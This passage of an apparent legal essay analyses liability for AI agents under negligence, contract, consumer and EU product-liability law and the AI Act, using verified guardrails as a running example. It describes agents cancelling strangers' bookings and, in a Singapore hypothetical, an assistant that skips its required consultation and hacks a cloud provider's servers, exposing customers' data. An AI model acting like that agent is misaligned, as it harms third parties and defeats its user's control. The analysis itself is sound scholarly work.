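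The first point depends on the kind of mistake. A reviewer who compares the policy with the specification should notice that a whole clause is missing. But an airline could argue that even a careful reviewer would have missed a subtle misreading, such as the cabin-change mistake that the *NOMOS* researchers also made. If the court agreed, a claim based on failure to review would not succeed, even though the specification was wrong.

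The airline might argue more broadly that an independent safeguard approved the action, so the company is not responsible. Colorado Lawyer's *AI Assisted Decision Making and Emerging Tort Liability* reports that defendants have long pointed to guidelines, vendors and decision trees as breaks in the chain of causation. It argues that what matters is how a company used a system, including how it structured decision-making authority. The airline chose the guardrail, wrote its rules and decided which tools it would control, so a court has little reason to treat the guardrail's approval as somebody else's act.

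### California's AB 316

A defendant might also blame the agent. *Acting with AI* explains that California's 2025 law AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system from raising this as a standalone defence. The airline therefore could not answer the passenger's claim by saying that the agent deleted the request on its own initiative.

The airline could still try to show that it reviewed the specification carefully, or that the passenger would have fallen ill even with the oxygen. AB 316 doesn't make the airline liable either, since a claimant who proves that the agent harmed him must still prove that someone was careless.

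Evidence of care becomes more valuable when a company can't blame the agent, because the company has to explain what it did to control the agent. A guardrail with records of testing and review is a good part of that explanation. Federal enforcement may develop similarly. According to Brinsa, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, although an official's position doesn't bind a court in a private lawsuit.

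### How a guardrail can count against its owner

The same records can also help the claimant. Och warns that claimants may use a company's internal AI policies as evidence of the standard it should have met, turning a statement of good intentions into a duty the company failed to perform. As early as 1935, a dissenting judge in a Supreme Court of Canada case would have accepted a railway's own operating rules as sufficient evidence of the care its employees should take.

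A formal specification reveals more than most internal policies because it is exact. Suppose the airline's specification requires an ownership check before a booking is cancelled but not before a seat is changed, although both tools use the same booking number. The passenger's lawyer would ask why the airline had no such rule for seat changes when it had recognised the risk for cancellations.

The log may be even more damaging. Suppose it shows that the guardrail blocked 40 attempts by the agent to cancel strangers' bookings in June. In July the airline gives the agent a new tool for partner bookings without extending the guardrail to it, and the agent uses the tool to cancel a stranger's booking. The airline could hardly claim that the mistake was unforeseeable, because the 40 entries showed the risk, as the earlier accidents did in *Ryan*. It may not help the airline that no employee had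 read the entries, since the railways were negligent over accidents they knew or should have known about.

Keeping no log is a poor way to avoid liability. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and either draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging or make that party disprove the claimant's case. Courts can already penalise a party that destroys evidence, though punishing a company for never having created a log would go further. A guardrail like LeanGuard also needs its log to enforce rules about earlier events.

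One risk is that lawyers will respond by advising companies to write fewer rules. Och gives better advice, which is that companies should keep internal policies realistic, match them to the level of risk and be able to show that they follow them. A verified guardrail is well suited to the last part because software enforces every rule in its specification. The airline also has one less reason to delay adding a missing rule after an accident, because US federal courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the defendant later fixed the problem.

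A company without a guardrail may eventually be worse off than one with a guardrail and embarrassing logs. In the worked example, the guardrail was worth buying only if the agent took forbidden actions in more than 0.92% of conversations. If a packaged product cut the total burden to $30,000, the threshold would be 0.2%. At that price, a claimant could make the argument that succeeded against the tugs' owner, that the device was cheap and reliable and at least some competitors already had it. Evidence that one company offered in its own defence would then help to show that others had been careless.

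### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Courts could avoid much of this argument if the law listed the safeguards an agent must have. Yiheng Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, proposed in *Acting with AI*, lists four. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which each person's plan includes the other's part and each adjusts to what the other does. The four requirements are meant to prevent an agent from appearing to share a plan with its user while doing something the user never agreed to, as happened at Davos.

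| Requirement | What the design must do | What a guardrail like LeanGuard supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification gates | Describe each high-risk action and get confirmation first | A confirmation tied to one exact action |
| Epistemic transparency | Show sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on the advice | Nothing |
| Runtime grounding | Check periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal | Little, because it compares calls with rules and not with the goal |
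| Forensic logging | Keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions | A log of attempted calls and their outcomes |

High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. A refund agent routinely takes such actions. The standard's main attraction is that a court can check for these features by examining the code, logs and interface, without having to decide whether a model's output was itself reasonable, which would take expertise that most judges and juries lack.

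The standard works less well when the victim isn't the user. In the case of the two passengers with the same surname, the woman in the chat could confirm the cancellation without noticing that the booking wasn't hers. The confirmation gate would have worked as designed, but the man would still lose his seat. He was not part of the conversation, so no amount of cooperation between the agent and the woman would protect him. A rule that checks who owns the booking would, but the standard doesn't specifically require one.

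*Moffatt* shows a different weakness. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct rule, and showing sources is part of transparency, so a court that only checked for a link might have been more lenient than the tribunal was.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against judicial outcomes. Users may also habitually approve whatever a gate shows them, and too many uncertainty warnings may overload them. These are reasons to doubt that having the features should be enough. The list would still be useful to a judge as a set of questions, particularly when a company's only safeguard is a guardrail, because the second and third rows show how much such a company has left uncovered.

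### Does negligence fit a risk that care cannot remove?

A company might do everything discussed so far and still run an agent that occasionally harms people. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. This matters because legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil lawsuits over rogue agents to depend mostly on negligence.

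A remaining risk doesn't by itself show that negligence law has failed. Hand accepted in *Carroll Towing* that every vessel will sometimes break from her moorings, and he required only precautions whose burden was less than the expected loss. Human employees also make mistakes that no reasonable employer could prevent. Herbosch (2025) similarly compares imperfect AI decisions with imperfect human ones in *Liability for AI Agents*, and questions the view that AI breaks existing liability law. MacKenzie (2025) likewise argues in *AI Tort Liability* that negligence principles can handle agents.

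The comparison with employees is less reassuring than it seems, because an employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistake even if the employer itself took care. When an agent makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee for the airline to answer for. Unless the claimant can show that someone else at the company was careless, he may receive nothing for an error that would have entitled him to compensation if a clerk had made it.

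Suppose the airline in the worked example takes every precaution the Hand test requires, and 200 customers a year still lose $150 each to mistakes that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Under negligence, those customers bear the whole $30,000, even though the airline could cover it by adding 30 cents to the cost of each conversation. Stronger evidence that the airline took care makes this outcome more likely.

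Critics draw different conclusions from this kind of problem. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Ramakrishnan defends negligence with qualifications, but would widen the duty to prevent economic loss and let some claimants reach a jury by showing that a system malfunctioned, without further proof of breach. Under such a rule, the man who lost his seat could begin by pointing out that the agent cancelled a booking he had never asked it to touch. The airline would then have good reason to show the jury its specification, reviews and logs.

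## When is a company liable however much care it took?

In the worked example, negligence law leaves 200 customers a year uncompensated. They may be compensated under contract law, consumer law or product liability, or if courts start to treat agents like employees. A company can be liable on any of these grounds even if it was careful. A verified guardrail then matters less as proof of care, but it may stop the agent from making an unwanted deal, help to show that a product had no defect, or keep the loss small.

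### Deals the company must honour

A company that breaks a contract is usually liable even if it tried hard to keep it, so the main dispute is often whether the agent made a contract at all. A human employee can bind his employer if he has actual or apparent authority. He has actual authority if the employer has told him that he may make the deal. He has apparent authority if the employer has led the customer to believe that he may, and the customer reasonably relies on it. For example, an airline may privately tell its ticket clerks never to waive a change fee, but a clerk who waives one can still bind the airline because the customer doesn't know about the instruction.

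These rules don't apply directly to an AI system, which is not a legal person. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). A court could also treat the agent's messages as the company's own, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* did with the chatbot's advice.

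A formal specification resembles the clerk's private instructions. Suppose the agent offers a passenger $300 to give up her seat on an overbooked flight. She accepts and leaves the airport, and the guardrail then blocks the payment because the airline's limit is $200. If the offer was binding, enforcing the policy has put the airline in breach of contract. The airline could avoid this by telling her, before she decides, that no offer is final until the booking system confirms it. The guardrail would then control the step that creates the contract, and she would know that the agent's authority was limited.

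The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how hard it can be to escape a deal that software has made. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, sets out the facts. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update some security credentials and lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. The majority of the court held the trades binding because B2C2's programmer had not known of the mistake when he wrote the program. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the result as a gross error.

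B2C2's program followed fixed rules, and nobody knows whether the majority's approach would extend to a language model that makes choices its programmer never considered. If an airline's agent sold a business-class seat for $5, the airline would have to show that the customer knew of the mistake to get out of the sale. A minimum price in the formal specification would not be evidence of what the customer knew, but a guardrail enforcing that minimum would have blocked the sale.

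### If courts treated agents like employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work even if the employer was careful. The rule applies only if the employee committed a legal wrong. An AI system can't commit one, so a claimant can't use the rule against an AI agent's deployer unless courts or legislators extend it.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should close this gap by treating them as such. A company is responsible for inaccuracies by the writers it hires and must honour the contracts its human agents sign. If it could avoid these obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace people even where the AI did worse work.

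This is a strong argument for treating AI and human workers alike, but doing so would not make a company liable for every mistake. One of Schneier's examples is a doctor who is liable for malpractice after giving dangerously wrong advice, and malpractice normally requires that the advice fell below professional standards. By analogy, a court would ask whether a clerk who did what the agent did would have been careless. A clerk who cancelled the wrong man's booking because two passengers shared a surname almost certainly would have been, but one who relied on a booking that a colleague had misfiled might not have been.

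The airline's own care would not be a defence to such a claim. An employer usually can't escape liability by showing that it forbade the careless act, so a rule in the specification wouldn't help much. The guardrail's log would still be useful, because the comparison with a careful clerk depends on which records the agent looked up and what the customer confirmed.

Developers may also face a version of this argument. PYMNTS reports that an American court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable.

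### Consumer law

Under consumer law, a company's liability often depends on how its conduct affects customers, not on how much care it took. The Hamm judgment against Aesthetify over its chatbot's false claims, for example, didn't depend on the company's care. A guardrail on tool calls would not have stopped those claims, but it can prevent an agent from charging a card without a recorded confirmation, and the record may help the company if the customer later denies agreeing.

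Companies may prefer to leave the risk with the customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. IMDA's paper, which draws on discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives, records a worry that every company in the supply chain will do the same until users bear all the risk. Statutes in Singapore and many other countries limit such disclaimers. EU consumer law may change. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026.

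### Software as a product in the EU

The largest change is in product liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and settles an old argument by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

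Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which includes the provider of an AI system. An airline that buys a finished agent and only uses it is probably not a manufacturer. It could become one by presenting the agent as its own product under its own name, or by modifying it so heavily that the changes create a new risk. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a software developer's guide for small firms, says that a business doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. That seems right for bought software, but the Directive's definition also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use. An airline that builds its own agent should therefore not rely on that view.

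A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's care is irrelevant, but a court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of them bear on guardrails:

- **Presentation.** A supplier that advertises an agent as "formally verified" may lead the public to expect more safety. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a statement of scope has limited value here.
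- **Unexpected behaviour.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.
- **Protective purpose.** If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, a court must consider its failure to do so. A guardrail sold separately would seem to fit this description.
- **Better products.** A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. An agent without a verified guardrail is therefore not defective just because a competitor has one.

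When the guardrail lets the agent delete the oxygen request during a seat change because no rule forbids it, the proof shows only that the guardrail correctly applied its rules. The passenger's complaint is about the whole agent, and the public can reasonably expect a seat change not to affect medical requests. The proof would help the company much more if the passenger claimed that the guardrail itself had malfunctioned.

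False advice is harder to classify. The Directive covers AI systems but not information, such as the content of an e-book. If an agent tells a passenger that she can safely fly without her oxygen and she falls ill, her lawyer will blame a defective AI system and the company's lawyer will say that she was harmed by information. The Directive doesn't clearly settle which is right.

### Why Moffatt's loss falls outside the Directive

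Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Compensation also covers the financial consequences of that damage, such as lost income after an injury, but someone who has suffered only financial loss cannot claim.

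| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes an oxygen request, and the passenger falls ill | Yes, including his lost income |
| Deletes a traveller's private photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes a car rental firm's customer database | No, because the firm used the data professionally |
| Cancels the wrong man's ticket, and he buys another | No, because he lost only money |
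| Gives Moffatt false advice about a discount | No, because Moffatt lost only money |

Nobody was hurt in Moffatt's case, and no property or data was damaged, so the same claim would fail under the Directive even if the chatbot was plainly defective. Moffatt could still sue for negligent misrepresentation or breach of contract, because the Directive doesn't affect other kinds of claim. Agents that handle bookings and refunds will mostly cause financial losses like this one, so reasonable care will remain important in the most ordinary disputes about them.

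### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult when the company holds all the technical evidence, so the European Parliament and Council added a duty for the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A court can protect trade secrets and can order the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

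A company with a verified guardrail is in a good position to comply, because an expert can read a specification and log like LeanGuard's in full, whereas a language model's internal calculations would mean little to a judge. The specification and log may also reveal the missing rule.

The claimant can also benefit from presumptions, all of which the company may rebut.

| What the court presumes | When | How the guardrail's records might help the company |
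|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | It can hand over the specification and log |
| Defect | The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The log may satisfy a legal duty to keep records |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | The log may show that an employee, not the agent, made the change |
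| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A replay may show that the harm would have happened anyway |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Clear records may make proof less difficult |

The last presumption matters most for AI. A claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the system works, and the legislators named machine learning as one source of complexity. A guardrail makes it easier to see why a call went through, but not why the model proposed deleting the oxygen request. A court might therefore apply the presumption to a defect in the model but not to a defect in the rules.

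Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals for implementing the Directive use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

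### The defence based on scientific knowledge

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This is much harder to prove than reasonable care, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. A company can't rely on what it knew or on what its competitors usually check. For software that the manufacturer can still update, knowledge that becomes accessible after the sale also counts.

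The defence would almost certainly fail in the oxygen case, because anyone who compared the specification with the written policy could have found the missing rule. It might succeed if a model behaved in a way that no existing test could have revealed, but the company would have to explain why the well-known unpredictability of agents was not the defect. Formal methods could also narrow the defence for companies that don't use them. If a proof attempt would have exposed a bug in a rule-checker, a manufacturer that relied on ordinary testing can't claim the bug was undiscoverable.

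Countries may depart from this defence within limits. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

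Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. At least four countries are therefore ready, and others may have finished during the autumn.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, its companies still can't count on avoiding the new rules. An injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A company that sells the same agent across Europe will also face the new rules in countries that have adopted them.

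### An agent that errs although everyone was careful

The Directive's exclusions leave open whether agents should carry strict liability of their own. The Singapore group tested this with an invented case. Alice tells her personal assistant, built by Company Y, to ask her before any purchase or other high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the cloud company's servers, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. Its written reasoning shows that it knew it should consult Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

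The victims would struggle to win a negligence claim. Company Y may not have owed a duty to strangers, the hack may have been unforeseeable, and it would be hard to tell whether the model, the surrounding software or Alice's instructions caused the behaviour. The group accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care. One answer is that people who release agents known to behave unpredictably have foreseen this risk, but a court might find that too vague to support liability.

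A verified guardrail might not have helped them. The agent worked by clicking and typing in a browser, and a rule against hacking is hard to express in terms of clicks and keystrokes. A guardrail that allowed only approved websites could have worked, but it would have greatly limited what a general-purpose assistant could do.

Under strict liability, the victims could claim from any member of a defined group, such as the model developer, Company Y or a deployer, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Supporters in the Singapore group valued this because it keeps the victims out of the technical dispute. Some compared the agent's behaviour to *Rylands v Fletcher*, the 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of fault. Others objected that this rule concerns dangerous things, and that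 a scheduling assistant is hardly dangerous.

### Innovation, insurance and incentives

The usual objection is that strict liability will discourage companies from offering useful agents. Schneier acknowledges that liability could make many current uses commercially unattractive, but thinks it would be good if Google had to invest until serious errors in its summaries became very rare. European politicians disagree about the same point. In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported a split over bringing back AI liability rules and quoted a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for physical injury but is less convincing for a chatbot's mistake about a fare, where the harm is small and the customer may have gained from quicker service.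 Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed another member, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

Open-ended losses are a better reason for caution about strict liability. An airline can budget for 200 mistakes costing $150 each, and an insurer can price them, but neither can easily estimate the losses if an agent breaks into a cloud company and exposes thousands of strangers' documents. The Singapore group discussed capping liability, limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, or applying it only to consumer services. The Product Liability Directive does not allow a financial cap.

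The worked example suggests that companies would still have a reason to take care under strict liability, although some members also feared that it would discourage care by treating careful and careless companies identically. Without a guardrail, the airline would owe customers $300,000 a year. A guardrail that prevented all those losses would cost $138,000, so the airline would save $162,000 by installing it, even though no court had examined its care. The airline still wouldn't pay extra for the proof, because it cost more than the losses it prevented.

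That calculation assumes that all the customers claim. If only a third did, the airline would owe $100,000 and the guardrail would no longer pay for itself. Negligence has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because customers who must prove carelessness are less likely to sue over $150. The group's other concern was that users would become careless if someone else always paid. The Directive partly addresses this by allowing courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

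### Who pays in the end

Under strict liability, reasonable care does not affect whether the victim receives compensation, but the companies may still argue about it among themselves. Under the Directive, an injured person can recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek money from the others under national law. The Singapore group similarly expected each company's share of the compensation to reflect its responsibility and control.

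Suppose a software company sells the airline an agent under its own brand. It buys the guardrail from a supplier but writes the specification itself, leaving out the oxygen rule. The passenger who falls ill recovers €90,000 from the software company, which then seeks the money from the supplier. The Directive exempts the maker of a component if the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product or to the instructions the maker received. The supplier can present the proof and replay the logged call to show that the guardrail did exactly what the specification required. That is almost what the exemption requires it to show, so the software company would probably bear the loss.

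If the supplier's adapter had misread the passenger's record, the proof would be much less helpful and the supplier could bear the loss. A contract may change that result, because the Directive expressly permits a software company to agree not to pursue a small supplier for defects in its component. The passenger keeps his €90,000 either way, because no agreement between the companies can limit what they owe him.

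## Does a verified guardrail satisfy the EU AI Act?

A verified guardrail can't satisfy the AI Act by itself, and most customer-service agents don't need one to comply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties that companies must meet before anyone suffers harm. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as an agent that decides on loans. A guardrail can partly meet several of these duties, but companies still have to analyse risks, test the agent and arrange for people to oversee it.

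### Which agents are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an independent assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use them as a benchmark.

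Annex III doesn't list answering questions about fares or paying refunds. The airline's agent isn't a safety component either, because a 2026 amendment excludes systems that companies use solely for customer assistance, convenience or efficient service. That leaves the transparency duties in Article 50. The provider must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must generally mark generated text in a way that other software can detect. Neither duty requires the agent to follow the refund policy. Air Canada's chatbot could have complied with Article 50 and still given Moffatt the same false advice.

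Small changes to an agent's job can change its status, as these examples show. The loan and hiring examples follow the Commission's draft.

| What the agent does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fare questions and pays refunds | Transparency duties only | The use is not in Annex III |
| Helps people complete a loan application | Not high-risk | It takes no part in assessing their creditworthiness |
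| Scores people who apply for a consumer loan | High-risk | Annex III lists credit scoring |
| Assesses customers only for holiday loans | Not high-risk | The draft treats travel loans as non-essential |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment and selection |
| Infers from callers' voices whether they are angry | High-risk | Annex III lists emotion recognition |

A company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding safeguards. The European Commission considers that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't make a hiring agent low-risk just by requiring an employee to approve its choices. The same reasoning should apply to a guardrail, because an agent that is allowed to approve loans only within exact limits still evaluates creditworthiness. A company also can't avoid the category by dividing the work among several small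 agents, because the Commission's draft treats linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

A guardrail might help a provider show that a borderline system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list, including those that perform only a narrow procedural task, provided that they don't profile people. A provider might claim, for example, that its agent only converts CVs into a standard format. Saying so in its terms of service won't be enough if its advertising promotes the agent for choosing candidates. A guardrail that blocks access to every ranking and rejection tool would be better evidence, although the agent could still rank candidates in a written reply.

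### When do the duties apply?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by more than a year for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content by systems that were on the market before then | 2 December 2026 |
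| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

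A credit agent that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether adding a guardrail would count as a significant change. If it did, banks would have a perverse incentive to leave old agents without one. Replacing the language model seems more likely to count, and companies do this often, so few agents may keep the exemption for long.

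### What does a guardrail contribute to each duty?

Suppose a bank builds and uses an agent that decides on consumer loans, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. The agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's records, and calls a tool to approve or decline the loan. A verified guardrail blocks any decision made before the agent has looked up the applicant's income, and any approval above €10,000 without an employee's consent.

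Article 9 requires a risk management system. The bank must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and keep its analysis up to date. The guardrail is one way to reduce a risk, but somebody has to identify the risk first. For example, the agent might decline too many people from poorer districts, and the guardrail would allow each refusal because no single one breaks a rule.

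A more elaborate guardrail could prevent some discrimination. FORGE, which tracks what influenced each action, could block any loan decision that depended on the applicant's recorded nationality. It would still allow decisions that depended on her postcode, which may be closely correlated with nationality. The bank would have to compare outcomes across groups to detect this. Article 9 also requires testing against measures and thresholds the provider set in advance. The proof doesn't replace these tests, so the bank still has to set a threshold for wrongly declined loans and test the system against it.

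A guardrail helps most with the logging duty in Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to automatically record events useful for identifying risks and monitoring the system. LeanGuard's log of attempted calls and their outcomes is close to what the bank needs, but the bank should also keep the conversation and the records that the model read. Without them, an investigator could establish that the agent checked the applicant's income before declining a loan, but not what else it had considered.

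The Act generally requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months. A bank that hopes to rely on them in court should keep them longer, since the ordinary German limitation period is three years and starts only at the end of a calendar year.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, particularly to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 14 Human Oversight*). A guardrail can't perform this duty because it is not a person, but it can help the overseer. It can hold a large loan until she approves it and show her which rule blocked a call. A single rule against all tool calls would also let her stop the agent from acting.

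The overseer must also be able to interpret the agent's output and overrule it. The guardrail helps little with an ordinary refusal, because its "allowed" verdict means only that the agent followed the rules. To decide whether the refusal was right, the overseer needs the applicant's file and enough time to read it.

Article 15 covers three qualities:

- Accuracy concerns the agent's decisions. The guardrail's proof has no bearing on whether the agent judged an applicant's finances correctly, so the bank needs separate tests.
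- Robustness means coping with errors and faults. LeanGuard's practice of denying a call when data is missing is a good example of failing safely.
- Cybersecurity includes resistance to people who try to manipulate the agent. The fall in successful attacks in LeanGuard's tests would be useful evidence, but the bank would also have to protect the model, the records and the guardrail itself.

Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies the relevant parts of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

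The deployer's duties in Article 26 mostly concern people and procedures. If the bank had bought the agent, it would have to follow the provider's instructions, appoint overseers with suitable training and authority, and monitor the agent's work. It would also have to make sure any input data it controls is relevant, tell applicants that it uses the agent, and stop using the agent if the bank has reason to think the agent presents a risk. A guardrail can enforce an instruction such as "do not use this agent for mortgages", but it can't train an overseer or give her the authority to overrule a sales manager.

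The company that supplies the guardrail has a duty too. Under Article 25, the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added breaches of this duty to those that can lead to a fine. The duty doesn't apply to tools that a supplier publishes under a free and open-source licence.

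### Does automatic enforcement protect the human overseer?

Critics argue that oversight duties make employees take the blame for faults they had little chance of catching. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, bases this argument on automation bias and on people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Employees are therefore least likely to be watching at the rare moments when an oversight law relies on them to intervene.

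Htin's main example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona. An Uber test car failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge". Another term is "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

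In some jobs, people can't catch an AI's mistakes by paying closer attention. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor can't check the result by looking at the same image. Htin describes the burden of this check, B in the Learned Hand test, as approaching infinity, so a strict reading of the test would excuse the hospital for not doing it. Htin fears that courts would instead judge with hindsight and treat an accident as proof that someone had been careless.

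However, Htin goes too far in suggesting that merely operating such a system could become a breach. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, but not every missed error is a violation. The Act also imposes its duties and fines on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer. Her employer, or a prosecutor or court applying other laws, could still blame her.

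A guardrail would relieve some of the burden on a person who reviews loan decisions. Suppose she has to check 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the guardrail enforces the exact rules, such as the loan limit, and sends her only the 40 decisions that need judgement, she has 12 minutes for each. Nobody can reasonably blame her for missing an approval above the limit, because the software blocks such approvals.

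But the other 360 decisions go through without her, and some may be wrong without breaking any rule, so she would also need to see a random sample of them. The bank has to define which cases "need judgement", and if it does this badly, she could be blamed for a refusal she never saw.

Blame may also move to the employee who approved the formal specification. If one of its 45 rules turns out to be wrong, a record that she compared them with the policy looks damaging, even if a model drafted the rules and her manager gave her an hour to check them. Htin proposes that companies design tasks to slow people down where necessary. In one example, a judge writes down her reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. A bank could adapt this by having the reviewer write down what each clause requires before she sees the model's version. The bank should also record how much time and authority she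 had, so that a court can see who made the decision that led to the error.

### What do the technical standards require?

The AI Act describes its requirements in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

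According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. It may help a bank organise its reviews and records, but it doesn't create a presumption that a loan agent is accurate or properly overseen.

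None of the European drafts appears to name formal verification of an agent's guardrail, or runtime enforcement of its rules, as a way to comply. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess whether a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. A proof that LeanGuard applies its rules correctly serves a different purpose, because it concerns ordinary software outside the network.

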